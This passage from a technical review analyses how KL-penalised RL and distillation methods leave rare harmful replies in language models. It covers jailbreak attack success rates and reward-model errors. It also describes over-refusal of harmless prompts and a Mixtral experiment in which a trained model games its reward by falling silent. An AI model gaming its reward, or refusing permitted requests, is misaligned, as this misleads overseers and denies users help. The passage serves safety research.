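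Fu and colleagues explain the trade-off in the usual terms, saying that mass-covering forward KL suppresses harmful replies more aggressively, while mode-seeking reverse KL preserves helpful ones. But on all five tests, the mixture of the two scores outside the range between them. One would expect a mixture to fall within that range, so chance differences between training runs may account for part of the pattern. They report only one training run per version, and they chose each version's best checkpoint by its score on these same tests.

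The theory predicts such small differences when the student can match its teacher, because both directions then have the same optimum. But the teacher's instruction indicates which prompts are harmful, while the student has to infer this without it. That may be impossible for disguised prompts, such as many in WildJailbreak, and the direction could then affect the final behaviour. All three versions still replied harmfully to about a fifth or more of WildJailbreak prompts, but the comparison doesn't show whether this was because they couldn't tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

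The forward KL here also differs from the one in SFT because it uses replies written by the student, whereas SFT uses a fixed collection of replies. The experiment changes how the loss weights possible next tokens, but the text always comes from the student. It also has no reward and no β, so it can't test the odds rule.

The paper's main text describes greedy decoding, which gives one reply per prompt, but an appendix describes three runs at temperature 0.6. The appendix is probably right, because one reply to each of StrongREJECT's 313 requests could not give a rate of 14.48 percent, while three replies to each could, with 136 harmful replies out of 939. Three replies per prompt are enough to measure an average rate, but not to distinguish a prompt with a harmful probability of one in a thousand from one with a probability of one in a million.

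### Reverse KL on fifty tokens

*SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method with a stronger teacher. The teacher was a copy of the model with a refusal direction added to its activations, and it refused almost everything, including more than 94 percent of harmless instructions. The student generated eight replies to each of only 100 harmful prompts. Training then reduced a reverse-KL loss on 50 "safety tokens", which the refusal direction had made much more likely.

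The table gives the average percentage of harmful replies over seven sets of harmful prompts. The greedy figures use one reply per prompt, and the sampled figures are averages over three runs at temperature 1.

| Model | Original, greedy | Original, sampled | SafeSteer, sampled | Teacher, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.9% | 2.7% | 1.0% | 0.04% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.6% | 4.4% | 2.1% | 0.01% |
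| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.3% | 5.9% | 4.9% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.8% | 4.0% | 3.9% | 0.00% |

Sampling at temperature 1 hardly changed the original models' averages. This fits the large increases Angell and colleagues found, because repeated sampling produces harmful replies to more requests even when the average reply is no more likely to be harmful.

The students remained far from matching their teacher. The teacher almost never replied harmfully, so it can't explain most of the harmful replies that remained. Training used only 25 batches, or 800 sampled replies in total. At the original models' rates on a similar set of prompts, only about 9 to 28 of those replies would have been harmful. SORRY-Bench contributes between 60 and 87 percent of the harmful-reply average after SafeSteer. It has its own scoring model, so some of the remaining harmful replies may reflect a different definition of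 harm.

The loss may be another reason. For each safety token, it adds p × ln(p/q), where p is the student's probability and q the teacher's. Summed over the whole vocabulary, these terms give a KL divergence, which is lowest when the student matches the teacher. But the probabilities of only 50 tokens don't have to add up to one, and each term is lowest at p = q/e, about 37 percent of the teacher's probability. If the teacher gives a safety token a probability of 0.99, the published loss would push the student's probability down from 0.90 towards 0.36.

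Li and colleagues conclude that mode-seeking reverse KL is better suited to learning refusals than forward KL. But for the forward version they report only mathematics and coding scores, not rates of harmful replies. Its average on these two tests at temperature 0 was 0.8 points lower for Qwen3-4B and 4.3 points lower for Qwen2.5-7B. The restriction to 50 tokens could also explain these lower scores. If the forward version used the same tokens, its loss was q × ln(q/p), which keeps falling as p rises. Minimizing this loss would give the safety tokens all the probability at every position, which would damage any other ability. In that case, the two versions had different targets, so the comparison provides little evidence about mode-seeking.

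The paper also compares SafeSteer with other methods, but these used different amounts of data. Under greedy decoding, one of them, DPO trained on an equal mix of helpfulness and safety preferences, raised Llama-3-8B's harmful rate from 3.8 to 15.8 percent but lowered Qwen3-4B's from 2.9 to 1.7 percent. Some of the sampled results for the other methods are also doubtful. For three of them on Qwen2.5-7B, six of the seven rates at temperature 1 match the greedy rates to two decimal places, which would be very unlikely with newly sampled replies.

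### Fixed replies or the model's own

Fu and colleagues also compared OPSA with SFT on five reasoning models, using the same source of prompts. For SFT, they generated replies from the original model with an instruction to refuse harmful prompts, removed unsafe replies with a classifier, and trained the model on the rest. OPSA trained the student on its own replies, generated during training, using the mixture of forward and reverse KL. The table shows average results for the three tests with harmful prompts and for the two with harmless prompts.

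| Model | Harmful replies: before | SFT | OPSA | Harmless prompts refused: SFT | OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.9% | 19.0% | 15.4% | 14.8% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 49.2% | 13.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.3% | 1.1% | 1.9% | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 73.3% | 42.0% | 32.3% | 13.9% | 6.3% |
| R1-Distill-8B | 54.8% | 10.0% | 8.8% | 8.0% | 4.1% |

OPSA left fewer harmful replies in four of the five models and refused fewer harmless prompts in four. Its composite score was also higher for all 24 combinations of data size and composition tested on Qwen3-0.6B, and for 22 of 24 on R1-Distill-1.5B. This is fairly consistent evidence for OPSA as a whole.

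The comparison between SFT and OPSA is weaker evidence for any single part of OPSA than for the whole method. SFT learned from one sampled token at each position, while OPSA learned from the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. OPSA's teacher also had an instruction to be helpful on harmless prompts. The researchers chose the teacher's refusal instruction from 30 candidates by how often each turned harmful replies to HarmBench prompts into safe ones, and they then included HarmBench in the evaluation.

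They attribute the advantage to the early tokens of a reply, where the teacher and the original model differed most. After training, OPSA was closer to the teacher than SFT, both early and late in the reply. But they measured closeness by the average of forward and reverse KL, the quantity OPSA minimises in training, so some advantage on this measure is expected.

In a more informative test, the researchers started the model's reasoning with a sentence that assumed it would comply, then sampled three completions for each of 159 harmful tasks. With R1-Distill-1.5B, the share of harmful completions was 14.3 percent after SFT and 3.6 percent after OPSA. With R1-Distill-8B, the shares were 8.2 and 0.4 percent. On-policy training usually has few harmful openings to learn from, but these models replied harmfully to most harmful prompts at first, so OPSA's training probably included many such openings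 early on. Its teacher could then train the student to turn back from them.

Only one of the tests used hundreds of attempts per task. It combined each of the 159 tasks with 113 human-written attack prompts and sampled three replies to each combination, for a total of 339 attempts per task. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, followed by the share of tasks with at least one success.

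| Model | SFT | OPSA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 12.8% / 99.4% | 9.9% / 96.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 21.5% / 100% | 12.6% / 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.4% / 90.6% | 0.7% / 61.6% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 26.1% / 100% | 31.5% / 96.9% |
| R1-Distill-8B | 10.8% / 98.1% | 20.9% / 98.7% |

A low average success rate for attacks can hide failures on most tasks. After SFT, only 1.4 percent of attempts on Qwen3-8B succeeded, but 91 percent of tasks had at least one success. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. On R1-Distill-1.5B, more attempts succeeded after OPSA than after SFT, but slightly fewer tasks had any success. On Qwen3-8B, OPSA halved the share of successful attempts, and the share of tasks with any success fell from 91 to 62 percent. If every attempt had the same chance of success, that share would have fallen only from 99 to 91 percent, so the remaining successes were concentrated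 on fewer tasks. However, the test mainly varied the attack prompts and took only three samples of each, so it does not measure the harmful tail for any single prompt.

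## Would a different anchor leave less harmful probability?

A safer anchor can leave far less harmful probability, because under the odds rule the optimal model's odds of a harmful reply are proportional to the anchor's. Most developers already benefit from this by anchoring to a model that has completed SFT. Changing the penalty is less reliable. A forward-KL penalty usually leaves more harmful probability than a reverse-KL penalty, and dropping the penalty makes the result depend entirely on the reward.

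### Anchoring to a model after SFT

*Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (Cha and Cho, 2025) calls the SFT model the de facto standard anchor and gives InstructGPT and Claude as examples. If SFT has cut the harmful probability in the running example from 90 to 1 percent, the odds of a harmful reply have fallen from 9 to 1/99, a factor of 891. Reinforcement learning with Δ/β = 5 then divides the odds by another 148, leaving a harmful probability of about 0.007 percent. With the pretrained model as the anchor, the same reinforcement learning leaves 5.7 percent, and Δ/β would have to be about 11.8 to match the two stages together.

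Because the reductions from the two stages multiply, harmful replies remain more likely after reinforcement learning wherever SFT suppressed them less. If SFT leaves a harmful probability of 50 percent on an unusual wording of the request, reinforcement learning with the same Δ/β reduces it to 0.67 percent, about a hundred times the probability on the ordinary wording. SFT also makes reinforcement learning harder to finish, because it leaves few harmful replies to sample and penalise.

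A safer anchor also lowers the reward-error floor. If the reward model scores 1 percent of the harmful probability as highly as refusals, the floor falls from 8.3 percent with the pretrained anchor to about 0.01 percent with the SFT anchor. This assumes that SFT reduced the misjudged replies as much as the others. It may not have, because SFT on refusals makes apologies more likely, including apologies that lead into compliance, which a reward model might mistake for refusals. If the 1 percent harmful probability remaining under the SFT anchor were all misjudged replies, the floor would be 1 percent.

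The anchor also has to be able to refuse. If it refuses a request once in a million tries, Δ/β = 5 still leaves a harmful probability above 99.9 percent. More generally, a KL penalty discourages replies the anchor lacks. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) mentions the name "poisonous anchor" for this problem and describes it as inherent in KL-regularised training, including DPO.

Cha and Cho studied this problem in distilled models, which tend to lose rare behaviours. In experiments with mixtures of Gaussians and with SmolLM2 language models, preference training worked better before distillation than after it. At the start of DPO training, the model equals the anchor, so the gradient is at half its maximum whatever the anchor's probabilities. This contradicts their argument that the gradient vanishes when the anchor rarely produces the preferred reply. The gradient fades later,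 once the model has raised the preferred reply's odds enough relative to the anchor, and the reply may still be rare then. The experiments concerned rare desirable behaviour. Distillation might also remove rare harmful replies, so the harmful tail could become larger or smaller.

### A safer anchor on harmful prompts only

The KL penalty normally compares the model and the anchor on the same prompt. Su and colleagues blamed this penalty for preserving harmful replies, and in 2024 they proposed giving the anchor a safer version of each harmful prompt. They call the method E-RLHF, after RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback. In their main experiment, the safer version began with "Please ensure your response adheres to community guidelines and ethical standards:". The model in training still saw the original prompt, and harmless prompts stayed the same for both. The optimum becomes

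π*(y | prompt) = π_anchor(y | safer prompt) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z

If the added sentence lowers the pretrained anchor's harmful probability from 90 to 50 percent, the odds of a harmful reply fall by a factor of nine. With Δ/β = 5, the harmful probability at the optimum is then 0.67 percent instead of 5.7 percent. Su and colleagues also claim that the method eliminates any harmful reply to which the anchor assigns zero probability under the safer prompt. A softmax anchor assigns every reply a nonzero probability under every prompt, so in practice the method only lowers the odds of harmful replies.

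When the penalty is very strong, the reward hardly matters, and the model learns to behave as the anchor does when given the added sentence. Su and colleagues connect this to *context distillation*, which trains a model to act as if a helpful instruction were present. The developers of Llama 2 used context distillation in safety training. OPSA, the self-distillation method of Fu and colleagues, uses the same idea without a reward.

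The researchers tested E-DPO, a DPO version of the method, on a public SFT model. GPT-3.5-Turbo rated the training prompts from 1 to 10, and those rated 6 or higher counted as harmful. The table gives the percentage of harmful replies. The averages cover plain requests and ten kinds of attack, and the AdvBench figures use 100 prompts. MT-Bench measures general helpfulness.

| Model | HarmBench, plain requests | HarmBench, average | AdvBench, average | MT-Bench score |
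|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 32.3% | 44.5% | 40.1% | 6.3 |
| DPO | 27.5% | 42.0% | 28.4% | 6.8 |
| E-DPO | 23.5% | 37.0% | 20.9% | 6.6 |

These E-DPO results come from whichever of four added sentences scored best on the same tests. With the other three, the HarmBench average was between 38.6 and 41.9 percent and the AdvBench average between 24.5 and 29.0 percent, so the weakest was no better than ordinary DPO. When the researchers trained only a small set of added parameters, the improvement on HarmBench shrank to 1.7 percentage points.

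Adding the sentence to harmless prompts as well removed most of the benefit. Three of the four sentences then gave a worse average than ordinary DPO on HarmBench, and all four did on AdvBench. The odds rule doesn't predict this, because the anchor on harmful prompts is the same in both cases. The difference presumably arises because the model uses shared parameters for harmful and harmless prompts.

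E-DPO still answered almost a quarter of plain HarmBench requests harmfully, so the tests show a moderate reduction in common failures. They provide no evidence about rare failures because they all used greedy decoding. MT-Bench does not directly measure refusals of harmless prompts. No independent group seems to have published a test of E-RLHF.

### A forward-KL penalty

A developer could keep the anchor and reverse the penalty, so that training maximises E[R] − β·KL(anchor ‖ model). Giving a reply y slightly more probability then raises the objective by R(y) + β × π_anchor(y)/π(y) per unit. At the optimum, this gain is the same for every reply, since otherwise moving probability from one reply to another would still help. Calling the common value Λ and solving for π(y) gives the formula in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*:

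π(y) = β × π_anchor(y) / (Λ − R(y))

Λ must be larger than the highest reward, and its exact value follows from the requirement that the probabilities add up to one. In the running example with the pretrained anchor, Δ = 1 and β = 0.1, this means

0.1 × 0.10 / (Λ − 1) + 0.1 × 0.90 / Λ = 1

The solution is Λ ≈ 1.011, so the harmful probability is 0.09/1.011, or 8.9 percent. The reverse-KL penalty leaves 0.041 percent at the same β.

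| β | Pretrained anchor, reverse KL | Pretrained anchor, forward KL | SFT anchor, reverse KL | SFT anchor, forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 68% | 0.37% | 0.50% |
| 0.2 | 5.7% | 18% | 0.007% | 0.17% |
| 0.1 | 0.041% | 8.9% | 0.00005% | 0.09% |
| 0.01 | practically 0 | 0.90% | practically 0 | 0.01% |
| 0.001 | practically 0 | 0.09% | practically 0 | 0.001% |

With a weak forward-KL penalty, the harmful probability is roughly β times the anchor's harmful probability, divided by Δ, so each tenfold cut requires a β ten times smaller. Under reverse KL, raising Δ/β by 2.3 is enough. This is because the forward-KL penalty rises much faster as the last harmful replies are removed. At β = 0.1 and a harmful probability of one in a million, the penalty rises at a rate of about 1.6 per unit of harmful probability removed under reverse KL and 90,000 under forward KL.

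Forward KL also offers less protection when the reward model overrates some harmful replies. Suppose again that replies making up 1 percent of the pretrained anchor's harmful probability get a reward of 1.1, while refusals get 1 and other harmful replies get 0. At β = 0.1, the total probability of harmful replies is 20 percent at the reverse-KL optimum and 90 percent at the forward-KL optimum. The forward-KL penalty discourages making the anchor's usual replies rare but doesn't directly penalize making a rare reply common, so the overrated replies can take all the probability left after the other replies get their small shares. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* notes that the forward-KL optimum can even include replies to which the anchor gives zero probability.

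Developers rarely choose this penalty at scale, which Cha and Cho attribute to unstable training, but some may have been using something close to it by accident.

### Which penalty does the training code apply?

Training code can't sum over every possible reply, so it estimates the KL penalty from sampled replies. Let r be a reply's probability under the anchor divided by its probability under the model. Three common estimates are

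k1 = −ln r

k2 = ½ × (ln r)²

k3 = r − ln r − 1

The estimators k1 and k3 both equal the reverse KL when averaged over the model's own replies. Developers often prefer k3 because it is never negative and usually varies less. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* reports that InstructGPT used k1 and that DeepSeekMath, which introduced GRPO, used k3.

An estimate can be right on average and still push the model in the wrong direction. Tang and Munos (2025) explain why in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*. Changing the model's parameters changes both the penalty on each reply and which replies the model produces. Code that differentiates the estimate as a loss captures only the first effect. With k1, the gradient then averages zero, so there is no penalty. With k3, it is the gradient of KL(anchor ‖ model), which they call the reverse KL and we call the forward KL. With k2,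 the gradient is correct even though the estimate is biased.

A developer who sets β = 0.1 in the running example and expects a harmful probability of 0.041 percent would then be training towards 8.9 percent. The effect on a single sample can be large. Suppose the model's harmful probability has fallen to 0.1 percent and the pretrained anchor's is 90 percent, so r is 900. With β = 0.001, the k3 loss pushes the probability of a sampled harmful reply back up with a weight of 0.9, which almost cancels the downward push from a reward gap of 1. The correct gradient would push it up with a weight of only 0.007.

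Tang and Munos confirmed the change of target in simulations with 100 possible outcomes, where training with k3 converged to the forward-KL optimum. They call the problem a bug, not a design choice, and warn that it might affect several open-source training libraries. Placing the penalty in the reward avoids the problem for k1, but *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) finds that k3 gives a biased gradient there too.

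In larger experiments, the effect of using k3 depended on how far the model was from its anchor. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics with β = 0.001, k3 and the correct gradient gave similar rewards for a given divergence. They suggest that the two directions of KL are nearly equal when the model stays close to the anchor. When they trained a model of the same size to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, which is much further away, k3 reduced the reverse KL only a little.

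That reasoning doesn't extend to the harmful tail. With the SFT anchor and β = 0.1, both optima are within 0.1 nats of the anchor in either direction of KL divergence, but their harmful probabilities differ by a factor of about 2,000. A test that measures average reward could easily miss this difference.

The calculations for the running example apply the estimate to whole replies, while most code applies it token by token. Both give the same result if the first token determines whether the reply is harmful. Tang and Munos show that if later tokens matter, the k3 loss does not follow the gradient of any standard divergence between whole replies. Even a correct token-by-token gradient omits the effect of early tokens on later penalties. In the imitation experiment, including that effect reduced the divergence faster.

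Some newer training methods correct the gradient. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) multiplies k3 by the ratio of a token's probability under the current model to its probability under the model that sampled it. When the two models are the same, the ratio is 1 and leaves the estimate unchanged, but its derivative adds the missing part of the gradient. The correction matters most for tokens that are much less likely under the current model than under the anchor, such as harmful openings after safety training. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) instead uses k2, which was more stable than k1 and k3 in its Sudoku experiments. Neither paper compares harmful replies before and after the change.

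### Weakening or dropping the penalty

Some recent training runs omit the KL penalty, partly to save computation. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model without the penalty (β = 0) and with it (β = 0.04). A training step took about 7.7 seconds without the penalty and 8.6 seconds with it, because the penalty requires computing the anchor's probabilities for every sampled reply.

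*ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to write database queries, lowers the penalty in stages. Without any penalty, the entropy of a small Gemma model's outputs fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps, and accuracy soon stopped improving. Training went better when β started at 0.005, fell to 0.001 after 40 steps and reached zero after 80. Neither run was safety training, so they show that such schedules are practical but not how they affect harmful replies.

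In the running example, dropping the penalty (setting β to zero) would gain little if the reward is accurate. With the SFT anchor, a reward gap of 1 and β = 0.05, the probability of a harmful reply at the optimum is already about two in a hundred billion. If the reward is faulty, dropping the penalty would not correct it.

Removing the penalty could make a reward error worse. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that without a penalty, a model can collapse onto a narrow set of replies that exploit the reward model's mistakes. Harmful replies that score even slightly higher than refusals would then replace them entirely. If the two score exactly the same, every split of probability between them earns the same reward, so the outcome depends on the starting model and on chance.

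The penalty also limits refusals of harmless requests. Suppose that the anchor refuses a harmless request 5 percent of the time, and the reward model mistakenly scores refusals 0.1 higher than helpful replies. At the optimum, the model refuses 12.5 percent of the time with β = 0.1 but 99.9 percent with β = 0.01. Su and colleagues say the penalty is meant to prevent this, since a model trained without it could drift into refusing everything. Weakening the penalty may also harm other abilities. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that at β = 0 the objective no longer refers to the original model, which can lead to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of skills that the reward does not measure.

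These drawbacks mostly affect harmless prompts, while a weaker penalty helps on harmful ones. This is a reason to treat the two kinds of prompt differently, as E-RLHF does with its anchor and Beacon does with its extra KL penalty on harmless prompts.

### Is closeness to a predictive model safe?

The options so far assume that staying close to the anchor gives at least some protection. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that it may not if the anchor merely predicts what trusted people would do. Suppose a trusted person never takes some harmful action, but the predictor can't rule it out and gives it a probability of 0.1 percent. KL(person ‖ predictor) is then only about 0.001, while KL(predictor ‖ person) is infinite. A model identical to the predictor would have zero divergence from its anchor but would still sometimes take the harmful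 action.

The main theorem extends this to an idealised predictor that weighs every computable hypothesis about how people act and favours hypotheses with short programs. For each hypothesis, another makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event and then switches to maximising the reward, so past data can't distinguish the two. If the event and the reward are simple to describe, the second hypothesis has only a slightly longer program, so the predictor must give it non-negligible weight. A model that always makes the switch can therefore get nearly the maximum reward with only a small KL divergence from the predictor. The bound on that divergence does not depend directly on how much data on human behaviour the predictor has. More data helps only by making unprecedented events more complex to describe, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly.

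A limit on KL divergence from the anchor doesn't keep rare harmful replies rare if the reward favours them. If the anchor produces some kind of reply with probability p, a model that always produces it has a divergence of ln(1/p). A limit of 10 nats would therefore allow a model to always give a kind of reply that its anchor gives once in 22,000 tries, and a limit of 20 nats would allow the same for one the anchor gives once in about 485 million.

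Cohen and colleagues tested part of their argument with the language model Mixtral. In simulated conversations of 256 tokens, a trained model played a teacher and the original Mixtral played a student. The teacher earned a higher reward when the student's replies sounded more positive, and a neutral reply earned 0.5. The researchers limited the teacher's total divergence from Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

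With a total divergence limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then fell silent too, and the teacher received a steady reward of 0.5 per exchange. Most of the divergence came from the first few silent turns, because Mixtral itself continued the pattern after that. With a limit of 10 nats, the teacher moved in the same direction with less success. GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the original model better than the trained teacher in 85 percent of comparisons at 10 nats and 89 percent at 20 nats. In longer conversations with the same total limit, silent turns were at least as frequent, although the divergence per token was lower. Developers who monitor only the average divergence per token could miss such a change.

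The experiment supports the claim that a trained model can amplify simple behaviour to which its anchor assigns low probability. It does not test the theorem's claim that reward-maximising behaviour is simple. Silence also does not count as a harmful reply in safety training.

As an alternative, Cohen and colleagues propose a *pessimistic* anchor. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose that three hypotheses remain:

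| | Refusal A | Refusal B | Harmful reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Hypothesis 2 | 65% | 34% | 1% |
| Hypothesis 3 | 60% | 38% | 2% |
| Pessimistic anchor | 60% | 30% | 0% |

The anchor's probabilities add up to only 90 percent, and in the remaining 10 percent of cases it asks a human for help. If the set contains the true hypothesis, the anchor never gives an action more probability than the trusted person would. The divergence from the anchor is then at least as large as the divergence from the person, so limiting it also limits the divergence from the person. Harmful replies that the person would never give have zero probability under the anchor, so any finite KL limit excludes them.

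There is no practical way yet to compute such an anchor for a language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might approximate it, but they hesitate to rely on one where mistakes could be catastrophic. The method also needs people available to help, although the chance that the model asks them falls towards zero over time. The guarantee covers only what the demonstrators never do, so it would not rule out harmful instructions from an anchor trained on ordinary web text, which contains them.
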